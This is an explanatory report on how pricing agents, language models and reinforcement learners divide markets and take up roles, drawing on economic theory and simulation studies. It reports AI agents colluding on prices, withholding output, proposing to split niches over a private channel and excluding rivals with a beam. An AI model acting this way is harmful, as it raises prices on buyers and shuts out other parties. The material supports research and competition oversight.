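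| How the firms would otherwise compete | Weight needed for a division | Weight needed to share each market |
|---|---|---|
| In quantities | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| In prices, with nearly identical products | close to 0 | 0.50 |

Under price competition, a firm that already shares a market can secretly undercut its rival and take all the buyers for a round, but a firm that first has to enter can't, because the rival cuts its price before the newcomer makes a sale. Under quantity competition, advance notice helps the newcomer because the rival responds by producing less. Entry then earns 800 instead of the 450 it would earn by surprise, and the weight that firms must place on future profits to stay out rises from 0.69 to 0.80. Agents that sell near-identical products and compete fiercely on price therefore have the most to gain from avoiding each other, if entry is visible and takes time.

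Byford and Gans also allow for mistakes, such as an overzealous manager who enters a market without knowing about the arrangement. The firms then earn higher profits if retaliation lasts one round and is proportionate to the intrusion than if the affected firms respond all-out. So a brief, limited clash between two agents doesn't rule out a lasting division between them.

If one market is so valuable that no firm would agree to leave it, the firms can all compete there and still divide the smaller markets among themselves. Byford and Gans suggest beer and soft drinks as a possible example, because the makers compete hard in supermarkets but sign exclusive deals with restaurant chains and sports venues. They add that exclusive deals alone do not prove collusion.

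### Would the agent stay out if its rival never reacted?

The innocent reasons and the threat can produce the same sales record, but they differ in whether staying out would still be the agent's best choice if its rival would never react. In that case, a firm with a unit cost of 75 would still stay out, while a firm with a unit cost of 50 that had stayed out because it feared for its own product would enter. Byford and Gans propose a similar test for small markets that firms have divided. They regard the division as inconsistent with competition if a second firm could earn enough in such a market to cover its entry cost.

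"Never react" should mean that the rival competes as usual in the market the agent enters, but doesn't retaliate in the agent's own market or respond more harshly than its current profit justifies. Suppose that firms compete in prices and the rival charges 70. If it kept charging 70 whatever happened, a firm with a unit cost of 50 could undercut it slightly and earn about 1,200 a round. But a rival that cared only about its current profit from that product would drop its price to just under 50, leaving the newcomer with nothing. If entering costs anything and the rival can see it coming, the firm has an innocent reason to stay out, which the test would miss if it held the rival's price at 70.

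Two sellers may also have different reasons for staying out of each other's markets. Suppose a village can support only one seller, who earns 100 a round, while two would each lose 20. In a nearby town, one seller earns 100 and two would earn 40 each. The town's seller has an innocent reason to avoid the village, because it would lose money there, so an analyst who examined only that seller would find nothing wrong. The village's seller would gain by entering the town, but may hold back because the town's seller could enter the village for a round to punish it. Byford and Gans call this predatory entry. With these figures, the threat deters the village's seller if its w is at least 0.5, and the town's seller is willing to carry it out if its own w is at least 0.25.

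An agent that fails the test is holding back because of its rival, but the failure doesn't show how much harm results. At a cost gap of 20, division raises total surplus but hurts buyers. Dollinger, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2024), in *R&D and market sharing agreements*, describe a case where even buyers can benefit. In their model, firms can form research alliances and can also agree to stay out of each other's territory, and the alliances are stable only if the firms make such agreements. The agreements themselves hurt buyers, but buyers are still better off with the alliances and agreements together than with no cooperation at all.

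### When outsiders cannot see the costs and risks

The main practical objection is that an outsider rarely knows what entry would cost or how likely it is to succeed. Suppose entry costs 1,000 and success is worth 3,560. Entering pays if the chance of success is above 28%. An analyst who knows only that the chance is between 20% and 40% cannot tell whether entering would pay. Byford and Gans acknowledge that the challenge for empirical work is to identify firms that could compete but tacitly agree not to.

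Even solid evidence of a high entry cost may not show that an agent stayed out independently. *Sustainable collusion on separate markets* (Belleflamme and Bloch, 2008) considers two firms that choose quantities and pay a fixed cost for each market they serve. If that cost is large enough, the firms find it easier to sustain a division than to restrict their output in shared markets. In the two-product example with costs of 40 and 50, a fixed cost of 100 a round halves the gain from entering, from 200 to 100, and lowers the weight on future profits needed to sustain the division from 0.36 to 0.18. The firm would still enter if it did not fear retaliation. A defence based on entry costs therefore has to show that they exceed the profit available from entering.

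A firm's behaviour in other markets can be better evidence than its own estimates. In 2007 the Spanish competition authority fined four savings banks in the Basque Country and Navarre more than €24 million for dividing territory between 1990 and 2005. During that time the banks expanded strongly in other provinces, but none opened a branch in another's traditional area, according to Roldán. A shortage of money or a general dislike of risk would not easily explain that pattern. The authority also had minutes of a 1990 meeting where the banks' leaders reaffirmed the territorial status quo. Without such documents, an analyst would have to check whether the avoided provinces were less profitable than those the banks entered.

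Byford and Gans suggest looking at whether firms serve different markets after a merger. If a merger removes the rival that could retaliate, and a firm then enters territory it had long avoided, entry costs were probably not what kept it out. The inference is weaker if the merger also changed the firm's own costs or left the market with fewer sellers.

Some of these costs are easier to find when software makes the decisions, because its instructions or accounts may list entry fees and capacity limits. But the agent that sets prices may not be the one that decided to stay out of a market. Byford and Gans point out that senior managers can divide territories without telling local managers, who still compete normally wherever they meet a rival. Similarly, a firm could give its agent a list of permitted markets and let it compete as hard as it can within them. The agent would have an innocent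 reason to stay out of other markets, so the test would have to apply to whoever wrote the list.

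## What happens when selling agents meet in several markets?

Researchers who simulate a market set the costs themselves, so unlike outsiders studying real firms, they know whether a seller could profit by entering a market it avoids. In simulations with several products or groups of customers, both language models and Q-learning programs have divided the market without communicating. The harm to buyers varied widely, and the agents sometimes stayed out of each other's markets without a threat of retaliation.

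### Language models selling two products

In the May 2025 revision of their 2024 study, Lin and colleagues tested six language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3. In each run, two copies of one model chose quantities for 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. The main setting used the same costs as the earlier example, 40 and 50.

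In a run that the researchers present as representative, two copies of GPT-4.1 divided the products completely. The concentration index reached 1 for both, and consumer surplus was about 73% of the level in the competitive benchmark. It would have been 67% if each firm had sold the most profitable quantity of its own product, so the agents came close to what two monopolists would do.

Other divisions were much less harmful. The 2024 version of the study used the older models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that those agents often sold more than a monopolist would, and frequently settled on a split of about 80 units to 5. If each firm sells 80 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 5 of the other, the price is 57.5, which is less than buyers would pay under ordinary quantity competition.

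| Outcome with costs of 40 and 50 | Units of each product | Price | Concentration index | Consumer surplus relative to the benchmark | Profits per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition in quantities | 73.3 | 63.3 | 0.54 | 1 | 1,444 |
| Most profitable division | 60 | 70 | 1 | 0.67 | 1,800 |
| GPT-4.1 run (units, price and profits inferred from the surplus ratio) | about 62 | about 69 | 1 | 0.73 | about 1,800 |
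| Split of 80 to 5 | 85 | 57.5 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 1,438 |

Firms that split their output 80 to 5 specialize heavily but earn no more than competing firms would. They would have to sell less to profit from the division. Lin and colleagues conclude that many of their models could divide the market, but only a few limited production at buyers' expense.

Runs with smaller cost differences provide cleaner evidence of harm, because the firms have less reason to favour one product. In the GPT-4.1 run with costs of 49 and 50, the high-cost maker would have sold about 33 units of each product under quantity competition. For each product, moving those units to the cheaper maker would save at most 33, while buyers would lose 483 if the firms then charged the monopoly price.

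The researchers also ran all six models with both firms' costs at 50 for both products, so that dividing the products between the firms saved no costs. With GPT-4.1, they repeated this setting and the main one five times at each of three temperatures, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Both concentration and consumer surplus differed significantly from the competitive benchmark at all three temperatures, so the result did not depend on using one particular temperature.

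The significance test repeatedly redraws blocks of seven rounds from a run and recalculates the average. This guards against mistaking a few unusual rounds for a lasting pattern, but it can't show how often a new run would end in a division, and five runs per setting give only a rough idea of that.

### Did the agents fear retaliation?

Lin and colleagues attribute the lack of re-entry to an expectation of retaliation, but the agents may have left in the first place for a simpler reason. The researchers told the agents that producing very little of a product, "or even none", could be justified if it raised profit, especially when costs were high. An agent that follows this advice may drop its high-cost product without taking its rival into account.

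The agents also mentioned losses in their notes. One GPT-4.1 agent recommended leaving a product when "total B market supply keeps prices below marginal costs". The price falls below a unit cost of 50 only when more than 100 units are on sale, far more than the 73.3 that competing firms would sell. A Claude agent with equal costs considered dropping a product for the same reason. These agents seem to have left during a glut, when leaving made sense whatever the rival planned to do next.

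The agents' staying out after the glut is harder to explain this way. Every round, each agent saw the prices of both products, including any it no longer sold. In the representative run, a firm that could make the abandoned product for 50 would have seen it selling for almost 70. The researchers had also advised the agents to keep testing changes of 15 to 20 units in either direction. Selling 20 units of the rival's product would have been the most profitable way to enter, at least for one round. The agents may still have failed to connect the prices with the advice.

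One GPT-4.1 agent did plan to watch for the competitor's return to its main product, or for "sudden retaliation/expansion" in the other. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the agent kept to one product to avoid provoking its rival. But the agent also complained of thin margins on the other product and planned to sell even less of it. Those margins would be reason enough to keep to one product, even without any fear of retaliation.

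The researchers report no re-entry, but their appendix includes a Claude agent that was considering it. The agent had noticed that its competitor was selling less of the abandoned product, and concluded that "complete specialization may not be optimal long-term". This does not prove that the agent returned to the product, but it does show that at least one agent regarded the division as temporary.

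Nobody made an agent re-enter a market to see how its rival would respond. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* points out that collusion depends on how agents would react, and that earlier work with language models only inferred punishment from ordinary play or from the agents' writing and plans. The two-product runs with equal costs are good evidence that language models can divide a market in a way that hurts buyers, but much weaker evidence that the threat of punishment sustains the division.

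### Newer models and mixed pairs

None of the six models is newer than spring 2025, and each played only against a copy of itself. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reran the game with three later models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs 15 times each. Without any measures to prevent collusion, 50% of the 90 runs fell into the most severe of their five categories, and another 21% fell into the next most severe.

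These categories measure concentration and specialization, not price. With costs of 40 and 50, firms competing on quantity would each make 64% of their output in the product that costs them less to make. A run counts as severe if either firm makes more than about 84% of its output in one product, even if that firm still makes the other product and buyers don't pay more.

The profits are a reason to doubt that they did. If the firms had competed in quantities, they would have earned a combined 2,889 a round. Their total profit averaged 79,829 per run, which competing firms would earn in about 28 rounds. Each agent could see up to 30 rounds of market history. If the runs lasted at least that long, the agents earned less on average than ordinary competitors would have, perhaps because they specialized but sold too much, as in the 80-to-5 split.

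Pairing different models did not reliably prevent specialization. On a scale from 0 to 4, the three identical pairs averaged between 2.8 and 3.2, while the three mixed pairs averaged between 2.9 and 3.6, with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring highest. Agents can therefore settle into separate products even when their firms use different models.

### Learning programs that divide up customers

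In the August 2026 version of their study, Xu and colleagues removed costs as an explanation. In their simulated market, two Q-learning programs sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Buyers arrive one at a time, each with a label that both sellers can see and that might stand for a location or a type of phone. Each seller picks one of 200 prices, and the buyer takes the cheaper offer. In the simplest version, every buyer is willing to pay 12.5, so the labels contain no useful information about what to charge.

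The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each number of labels. They call a group of customers exclusive if one seller ends up charging less than the other does, and shared if both charge the same.

| Number of customer groups | Exclusive to one seller | Exclusive, with a price of at least half the buyer's valuation | Shared, with a price of at least half the buyer's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 76.8% |
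| 2 | 92.6% | 46.3% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 88.8% | 26.6% | 8.2% |
| 8 | 86.7% | 17.8% | 7.7% |
| 16 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 7.6% |

When there was more than one group of buyers, over 86% of groups ended up with a single seller. Many of these divisions did buyers little harm. With 16 groups, only about one in seven single-seller groups had a price of at least half the buyer's valuation. In the others, the seller may have won the customers by charging a low price. But with two groups, half of the single-seller groups paid at least 6.25, which is 50 times the competitive price of 0.125.

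The high prices hurt buyers but don't reduce total surplus, because a buyer willing to pay 12.5 still buys at 6.25. Judging the division by total surplus alone would therefore miss the harm. The division also produces no cost savings to offset the buyers' loss, because neither seller has a cost advantage with any group.

### How a program learns to give up customers

In the main simulations, the division comes from how Q-learning estimates future profit. The programs cannot follow a rule such as "cut the price if the rival did" because they don't store past prices. Their tables contain only the current buyer's label and the prices they could charge.

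Each update includes 95% of the program's best estimate for the next buyer's group. Money earned from one group therefore raises the estimates for other groups. Xu and colleagues call these effects spillovers.

Suppose there are two equally common groups. Seller A wins group 1 and seller B wins group 2, both at a price of about 10. A's table then develops as follows:

1. When a buyer from group 1 arrives, A earns 10. This keeps the estimate for its current price in group 1 high.
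2. When a buyer from group 2 arrives, A loses the sale and earns nothing. But half the time the next buyer will be from group 1, so A still adds a large estimate of future profit to the entry for its losing price.
3. That entry rises even though the price never wins a sale. Over many rounds, A's estimates settle at around 105 for its price in group 1 and 95 for its price in group 2.
4. A would undercut B in group 2 only if it had a higher estimate for a lower price. It may have last updated that estimate during a price war, when future profits looked small. Suppose it is 30.
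5. A picks the price with the estimate of 95 and leaves group 2 to B. It changes the estimate for a lower price only when it tries that price, and by this stage it rarely experiments.

A would gain by undercutting B. It could win a buyer from group 2 for just under 10 without losing anything in group 1 that round. But at the researchers' learning rate of 0.15, one successful attempt would raise A's estimate only from 30 to about 41. If nothing else changed, A would have to try the same price about 13 times before the estimate passed 95. B does not need to punish A, because A never learns that undercutting is profitable.

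With only one group of customers, a seller that keeps losing has no income from another group to keep up its estimate of what its current price earns. The estimate falls until another price looks better, and the seller switches. High prices can last only if both sellers happen to settle on the same high price and share the buyers. With two groups, each seller can win one group even if their prices differ, so dividing the customers is easier than arriving at a shared price.

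The prices emerge from repeated price wars. The sellers undercut each other until their estimates for low prices fall below those for higher ones, then both jump to higher prices. As they experiment less, one of these jumps eventually lasts. If it leaves each seller with some profitable customers, the spillovers help keep both sellers' prices in place.

### Why more customer groups meant less collusion

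Spillovers can also preserve low prices. A seller that earns well from one group has high estimates for the prices it currently charges the others, even if those prices are competitive, so it has little reason to change them. When there are many groups, high profits in a few are enough to keep prices low in the rest. Collusion in one group therefore tends to accompany competition in another. This differs from Bernheim and Whinston's theory, in which profits in one market strengthen the threat of retaliation that sustains collusion in another.

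Xu and colleagues tested the explanation with buyers whose valuations ranged from 5 to 20. They measured collusion on a scale from 0, where profits are at the competitive level, to 1, where they are at the monopoly level. Collusion measured 0.74 when the sellers could not tell buyers apart, and 0.61 when they could identify all 16 valuations but used a separate program for each. It fell to 0.26 when each seller used one program for all 16 groups, which made spillovers possible. Linking the groups therefore accounted for about three quarters of the decline, and knowing more about the buyers accounted for the rest.

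With four or more groups, prices tended to stay closest to the monopoly level for the buyers with the highest valuations. An investigator who looked only at average prices could therefore miss a division that mainly affected the most valuable customers.

When the programs could remember the last prices and the last customer group, collusion still fell as the number of groups rose, contrary to the standard pattern. It was also much lower than without memory. If the programs had relied on punishment, memory should have helped them collude, though it also gave them a larger table to learn. The main patterns also appeared when all groups bought at the same time and when the programs used a different learning rule, SARSA.

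Sellers may also divide customers when only one of them can tell groups apart. In one setting, the better-informed seller could identify all 16 valuations, while its rival had to charge everyone the same price. The better-informed seller gave up many high-valuation buyers and charged its own customers about a third of what they were willing to pay. It earned 2.10 a round and its rival 2.24. The researchers describe this as bait that taught the rival to keep its price high. But the better-informed seller could have roughly tripled its profit for one round by setting the best prices against its rival's current price. Its pricing may therefore reflect a failure to learn as much as a successful strategy.

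Firms could make matters worse for buyers without coordinating, just by choosing how much data to give their programs. Only one combination the researchers tried was stable, meaning that neither firm could earn more by changing its own data. In that combination, one firm distinguished four groups and the other none. Their combined profit was 6.63 a round, compared with 5.12 if neither distinguished any groups and 3.36 if both distinguished 16. It also left buyers with the least surplus of all the combinations.

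There is reason to doubt that these findings carry over well to real markets. The programs needed about five million rounds on average before their prices settled. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) objects to Q-learning research in general on the grounds that the programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. In this case, a rival that tested prices for itself would soon find that it could take the conceded customers.

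### Dividing auctions

In 2022, Banchio and Mantegazza found a related pattern, which they called market splitting, among Q-learning programs that bid for online advertising. As Xu and colleagues describe the study, advertisers compete in separate auctions for different search keywords. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each program chooses which auctions to enter and then automatically bids what the keyword is worth to its advertiser.

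Suppose two advertisers each value each of two keywords at 10. If both enter both auctions, the winner of each pays 10 and gains nothing. If they enter different auctions and there is no minimum price, each wins one keyword for nothing. Each advertiser then gains 10, and the company selling the advertising space loses 20 in revenue.

In this example the victim is a seller, and total surplus doesn't change because each keyword still goes to someone who values it at 10. With different valuations, the split might assign each keyword to the advertiser who values it most, but the auctions would have done the same and earned the company more money. So an efficient assignment wouldn't show that the advertisers needed to stay out of each other's auctions.

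The programs in this study chose directly whether to enter a market. In the pricing study, both sellers were always present and divided the markets through the prices they charged. Agents can therefore divide markets either by staying out of some of them or by pricing too high to win there. A record of which sellers were active in each market would show only the first method.

### What disrupts coordination?

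Most research on this question has looked at prices for a single product, so it applies only indirectly to divisions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents built on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to maximize profit over a long period charged 22% more than the competitive price. The researchers then varied the number and type of agents:

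| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to data on its competitor's past prices | 7% |
| One patient language-model agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient language-model agent and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
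| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The effect of patience should carry over to a division that depends on threats, because an agent that optimizes only for the current round would enter the other's market immediately. Patience may matter less for the Q-learning division of customers, where an agent stays out because its estimates are wrong.

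If regulators stop sellers from seeing each other's prices, this may also be less effective against market division than against high shared prices. A seller may need its rival's past prices to detect a small price cut. But a seller that has had a product to itself can detect an entrant from its own market share, which Lin and colleagues' agents saw every round.

Using different software disrupts coordination only in some cases, and whether the agents learn in the same way seems to matter more than whether the same company made them. A language model and a Q-learning program did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 periods. Two language models of different sizes did, with the larger setting the price and the smaller following, although they took longer than an identical pair. Similarly, in the two-product game, language models from different companies specialized about as much as copies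 of one model.

Having more sellers made collusion slower and less stable, but three agents still raised prices further above the competitive level than two did, and the increase nearly disappeared only with five. None of these experiments shows what several agents would do with several products. If there were as many products as sellers, each seller could still have one to itself, so adding sellers might be less effective at breaking up a division of products than at lowering a shared price.

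### Sellers that pursue only current profit

In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) tested whether language models sell too little because they cannot work out the best quantity. Their agents used GPT-4, a much older model, and sold a single product. Against an opponent that always chose the competitive quantity, GPT-4 found its best quantity in all three runs. Against another copy of itself, it sold less, and average prices ranged from 10% to more than 80% above the competitive level. The high prices therefore probably didn't arise because GPT-4 couldn't optimize, although the experiment doesn't show what the agents expected their rivals to do.

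The researchers also studied five firms of different sizes. When language models ran all five, average prices were between 12% and 32% above the competitive level. The four larger firms held back production, while the smallest sold more than its competitive quantity and earned over twice its competitive profit. The researchers then replaced the two largest firms' agents with programs that chose the most profitable response to the others' last decisions. The price fell almost to the competitive level, and the remaining language models moved close to their competitive quantities.

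A program of this kind should also break up a division of products. In the market with costs of 40 and 50, it would start selling its rival's product, and if both firms kept responding this way, their quantities would approach the competitive levels. The program would still stay out when its cost was too high for entry to be profitable, so a firm using one could keep any specialization that made sense without a threat. The program needs reliable information about costs and demand, which the researchers could supply but a regulator might not have.

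### When agents can talk

Agents that can message each other can propose a division instead of finding one by trial and error. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents set prices for goods that cost them all the same amount. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In the first round, one agent also offered to coordinate "who covers which niches".

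That offer was a proposal to divide the market, made without any instruction to collude. But Anthropic reports only that the agents agreed on prices, and doesn't say whether they took up the offer. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Neither version shows them actually dividing the market. Anthropic also doesn't report which models played this game or how many times it ran, so we can't tell how often agents would make such an offer.

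## How does specialization arise among learning agents, and who can lose by it?

When agents that sell things split a market, their customers may be worse off. Most experiments on specialization have no customers, because the agents cook, clean or gather food. These experiments can still show why learning agents take up separate roles, whether the team produces more as a result, and whether some agents end up with little or nothing.

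### Measuring specialization

A simple measure of an agent's specialization between two tasks is the difference between the number of times it does each, divided by the total. An agent that picks 15 orders and packs 5 scores 10/20, or 0.5. The score is 0 if the agent does both tasks equally often and 1 if it does only one of them.

This measure covers one agent at a time. Two agents that do nothing but pick would each score 1, even though they have divided nothing between them. Mieczkowski and colleagues compare the agents with each other instead, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of each agent's actions that go to a given task, and let M be the average of the two. Then

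JSD = ½ Σ P₁ log₂(P₁/M) + ½ Σ P₂ log₂(P₂/M)

where each sum runs over all the tasks. The result is 0 if both agents have the same mix of tasks and 1 if they have no task in common. If one agent spends three quarters of its actions on picking and the other three quarters on packing, the JSD is 0.19, although each agent scores 0.5 on the simple measure. Mieczkowski and colleagues count a pair as specialists from a JSD of 0.5. In a mirror-image split of two tasks, each agent would need to spend about 89% of its actions on its main task to reach that.

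Neither measure takes account of output. In the earlier warehouse example, agent A picked an order in 2 minutes and packed one in 3, while agent B took 6 and 4:

| Division of work | Orders shipped per hour | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent handles its own orders | 18 | 0 |
| B packs, A picks and packs the rest | 21 | 0.58 |
| B picks, A packs and picks the rest | 16 | 0.52 |
| B only packs, A only picks | 15 | 1 |

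The most specialized pair ships the fewest orders, and A is idle for half the hour. The measures don't reflect the idleness either, because they use only how each agent divides its own actions among tasks. An agent that packs one order and then stops for the day scores the same as one that packs all day. The measures also leave out who receives what the agents produce.

### Does the team do better than generalists would?

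The warehouse agents had different abilities, but Mieczkowski and colleagues ask when equally able agents should specialize. Their answer depends on whether two agents can do the same step at the same time. They adapt Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes how much extra processors can speed up a job if some of the work can't run in parallel.

Let fᵢ be the share of the total time that step i takes, and Bᵢ the number of agents that can do that step at once. Narrow passages and scarce equipment both reduce Bᵢ. Adding an Nth agent speeds up the step by a factor of

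sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ)

and speeds up the whole job by

S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ).

With two agents, sᵢ is 2 if there is room for both and 1 if there isn't. Suppose half the work of making soup happens at the pot. With one pot, S is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or 1.33, so a second generalist adds at most a third to output. With two pots, S is 2, and each agent can make its own soup without blocking the other. The lower S is, the more a pair should gain by splitting the steps between them.

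The formula doesn't calculate what a team of specialists would produce. It also assumes that agents lose nothing by switching tasks and that steps never overlap, though a cook can fetch a bowl while the soup boils.

The researchers tested the prediction in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook and serve soup for a shared reward. They generated 3,200 kitchens that differed in layout, equipment and recipe, trained pairs by reinforcement learning, and analysed the best of five runs for each kitchen. About three quarters of the pairs specialized. The average JSD was 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two. The total number of workstations made no significant difference.

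Across kitchens, S and specialization had a correlation of −0.49. A classifier based on S was correct for 93% of the pairs it labelled specialists but only 46% of those it labelled generalists, so many pairs had specialized where generalists should have done well. In a smaller experiment with kitchens of equal size, the correlation was stronger, at −0.67.

Kitchen size mattered because it made learning harder. In a third experiment, the researchers enlarged a kitchen without changing the best way to work in it:

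| Recipe | JSD, smallest kitchen | Reward, smallest kitchen | JSD, largest kitchen | Reward, largest kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One onion | 0.75 | 24.8 | 1.00 | 24.3 |
| Three onions | 0.31 | 13.7 | 0.75 | 6.7 |

When agents made one-onion soup, they specialized more in larger kitchens but earned about the same reward, so less specialized pairs did as well as complete specialists. When they made three-onion soup, which two generalists would have done best, the reward halved in larger kitchens. The researchers suggest that agents specialize because a narrow role is easier to learn when there is more to explore. But specialization may not have caused the whole drop in reward for three-onion soup, because the reward fell just as far when the agents couldn't reach the added space, without a consistent rise in specialization.

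Learning agents can settle into separate roles that make their own team worse off, even when they share a reward and have no rival to avoid. So if two sellers learn to divide products between them, that is only weak evidence that the division saves costs.

In the revised version of their study, Mieczkowski and colleagues also tested battles in which any number of agents can act at once and a simpler simulation in which only one agent at a time can use each resource. Specialization closely matched the prediction in both of these extreme cases. *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026) extends the work to people in seven experiments. Human pairs specialized much as the theory predicted. Software agents, however, could occasionally get round a bottleneck through precise timing that people couldn't manage, so a bottleneck such as a single pot doesn't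 prove that two software agents need separate roles.

### Roles that designers build in

Agents may also specialize because their designers reward them for it. An early example is ROMA, a method for training teams to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, describe. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

L = L_TD + λ_I × L_I + λ_D × L_D

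The term L_TD measures errors in predicting the team's reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. L_I is low when an agent's behaviour over time reveals its role, which discourages agents from switching roles at random. L_D is low when any two agents either have similar roles or behave very differently. The designers choose the weights λ_I and λ_D, which determine how strongly training pushes the agents towards specialization.

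The method outperformed earlier ones, and the roles were flexible. In one battle, roles depended at first on the agents' positions and later on how badly injured they were. The healthiest agent moved forward to draw fire away from weaker teammates. That agent took on the most danger, but its own reward didn't suffer because the whole team shared one reward.

A high specialization score in such a team partly reflects the designers' choice. Finding out what the roles contribute requires training the same team without the extra terms, as Wang and colleagues also did. An investigator who finds two selling agents in separate markets should likewise check whether somebody rewarded them for staying apart.

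### What does each agent get?

Agents that earn separate rewards can gain by shutting others out. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied twelve agents that gather apples on a shared map. An apple is more likely to grow back if other apples remain nearby. The chance per step is 10% with more than four nearby, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but together they can strip the map bare. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps of the 1,000-step game.

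The researchers measured sustainability as the average time at which agents collected their apples. If the supply lasts, this is near the middle of the game, and if the agents strip the map early, it is much lower. For equality, they used

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is what agent i collects and N is the number of agents. Equal shares give 1. If one of twelve agents collects everything, E is 0.08.

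The agents did well at first, when they moved at random and left many apples unpicked. As they learned to gather faster, they exhausted the supply, and their total harvest fell to less than half its starting level. They then learned to use the beam on each other. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples recovered, and the harvest eventually rose slightly above where it had started. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often picked all the apples before the game ended.

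The researchers let only one of the twelve agents use the beam, to see whether it would claim a territory. That agent kept the others out of a small part of the map and maintained a healthy supply there. The other eleven mostly exhausted the supply elsewhere and collected less.

When every agent could use the beam, inequality was higher on maps where agents could keep others out more easily. A walled region with a single entrance was easier to defend than a region with several entrances or no walls. The first agent to learn how to exclude others lost its lead over time if the regions were equally rich, but kept it if one region was richer than the rest. An analyst would therefore need to follow the agents for some time to tell a temporary advantage from a lasting one.

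Some exclusion helped the group, but self-interest led agents to exclude each other too much. Late in training, an agent did better with a policy that used the beam, whatever the others did. Yet the average reward was highest when seven agents had policies that didn't use it. Perolat and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium, in which everyone uses the beam, is worse for the group.

Agents can also preserve a shared resource without force. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained seven agents built on small language models to play a similar game, Commons Harvest. Untrained agents destroyed all six patches of apples by about step 200 of 400. After training, about two agents harvested while the rest waited, and about 2.5 patches survived to the end. The average harvest rose from 77 apples to 98. But each agent's reward was the team's total,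 so the agents that waited lost nothing by it. Agents with separate rewards would need another reason to wait.

### Are the gains shared?

In another game, Cleanup, specialization helps the whole group, but some agents clean a river while others eat apples. Seven agents share the river and an orchard, where apples grow only while the river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing directly and takes time away from eating.

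Mao and Perrault again rewarded every agent for the team's total, and gave each one its own trainable weights on top of a shared language model. Without being assigned roles, three agents became eaters, three cleaned the river and ate nothing, and one hardly moved. The researchers checked for these roles in only one training run. The 57 to 60 apples reported for each eater add up to far more than the team's average of 93, so the individual counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

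When all seven agents shared one set of weights, they behaved alike and collected only 0.1 apples on average. Other generalists might do well, such as a team whose members took turns cleaning. A better comparison is a team with separate weights whose agents wrote out their actions freely instead of choosing from a menu like the specialists. All seven ate, none kept a fixed role, and the team averaged 60 apples, though results varied widely. The menu prevented impossible actions, so specialization may explain only part of the specialists' lead.

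If both averages are accurate, the specialists' extra output could compensate the agents that don't eat. The other team's sixty apples come to about 8.5 for each of its seven agents. If the three eaters in the specialist team gave 8.5 apples to each of their four teammates, they would still have about 20 each, and everyone would do at least as well as in the other team. Without such sharing, the three eaters keep everything, and equality on Perolat and colleagues' scale is only 0.43.

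Whether anyone loses therefore depends on whom the agents serve. If all seven work for one farm, it doesn't matter that the four cleaners pick nothing, because the farm receives the whole harvest. If each works for a different household that receives only what its own agent picks, four households get nothing, even though their agents' cleaning helps feed the other three.

Agents with separate rewards can also share the gains through trade. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) built a simulated market with five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers. An Apple Farmer at a ripe tree has a 100% chance per step of picking apples but a 5% chance of picking bananas. It earns 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. These figures are reversed for Banana Farmers.

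An Apple Farmer needs 20 steps on average to pick two bananas, but only one step to pick two apples that it could exchange for them. Before the agents learned to trade, each slowly picked the fruit it wanted to eat. Learning to trade was hard partly because an agent that has learned to eat fruit tends to eat everything it picks, leaving it nothing to offer.

The researchers assigned these skills and tastes, so the farmers' specialization was only partly the agents' own discovery. They assigned them because agents without fixed roles learn to supply themselves much more easily than they learn to trade, even when trading would earn everyone more. Reinforcement learning can therefore lead to too little specialization as well as too much. In Overcooked, narrow roles were easier to learn, but here specializing benefits an agent only if another agent has learned to trade.

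One role, that of merchant, did emerge without being assigned. In some versions of the market, apples were plentiful in one region and bananas in another, so prices differed between the regions. Some agents then began buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

The gains from trade may be unequal. Leaving aside the time spent picking, trading one apple for one banana gains each farmer 7 points, because each gives up something worth 1 and receives something worth 8. If the Banana Farmer demands three apples for its banana, it gains 23 points and the Apple Farmer gains 5. Both still benefit, so their willingness to trade doesn't show that the price is competitive.

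### Can an agent take on the other's role?

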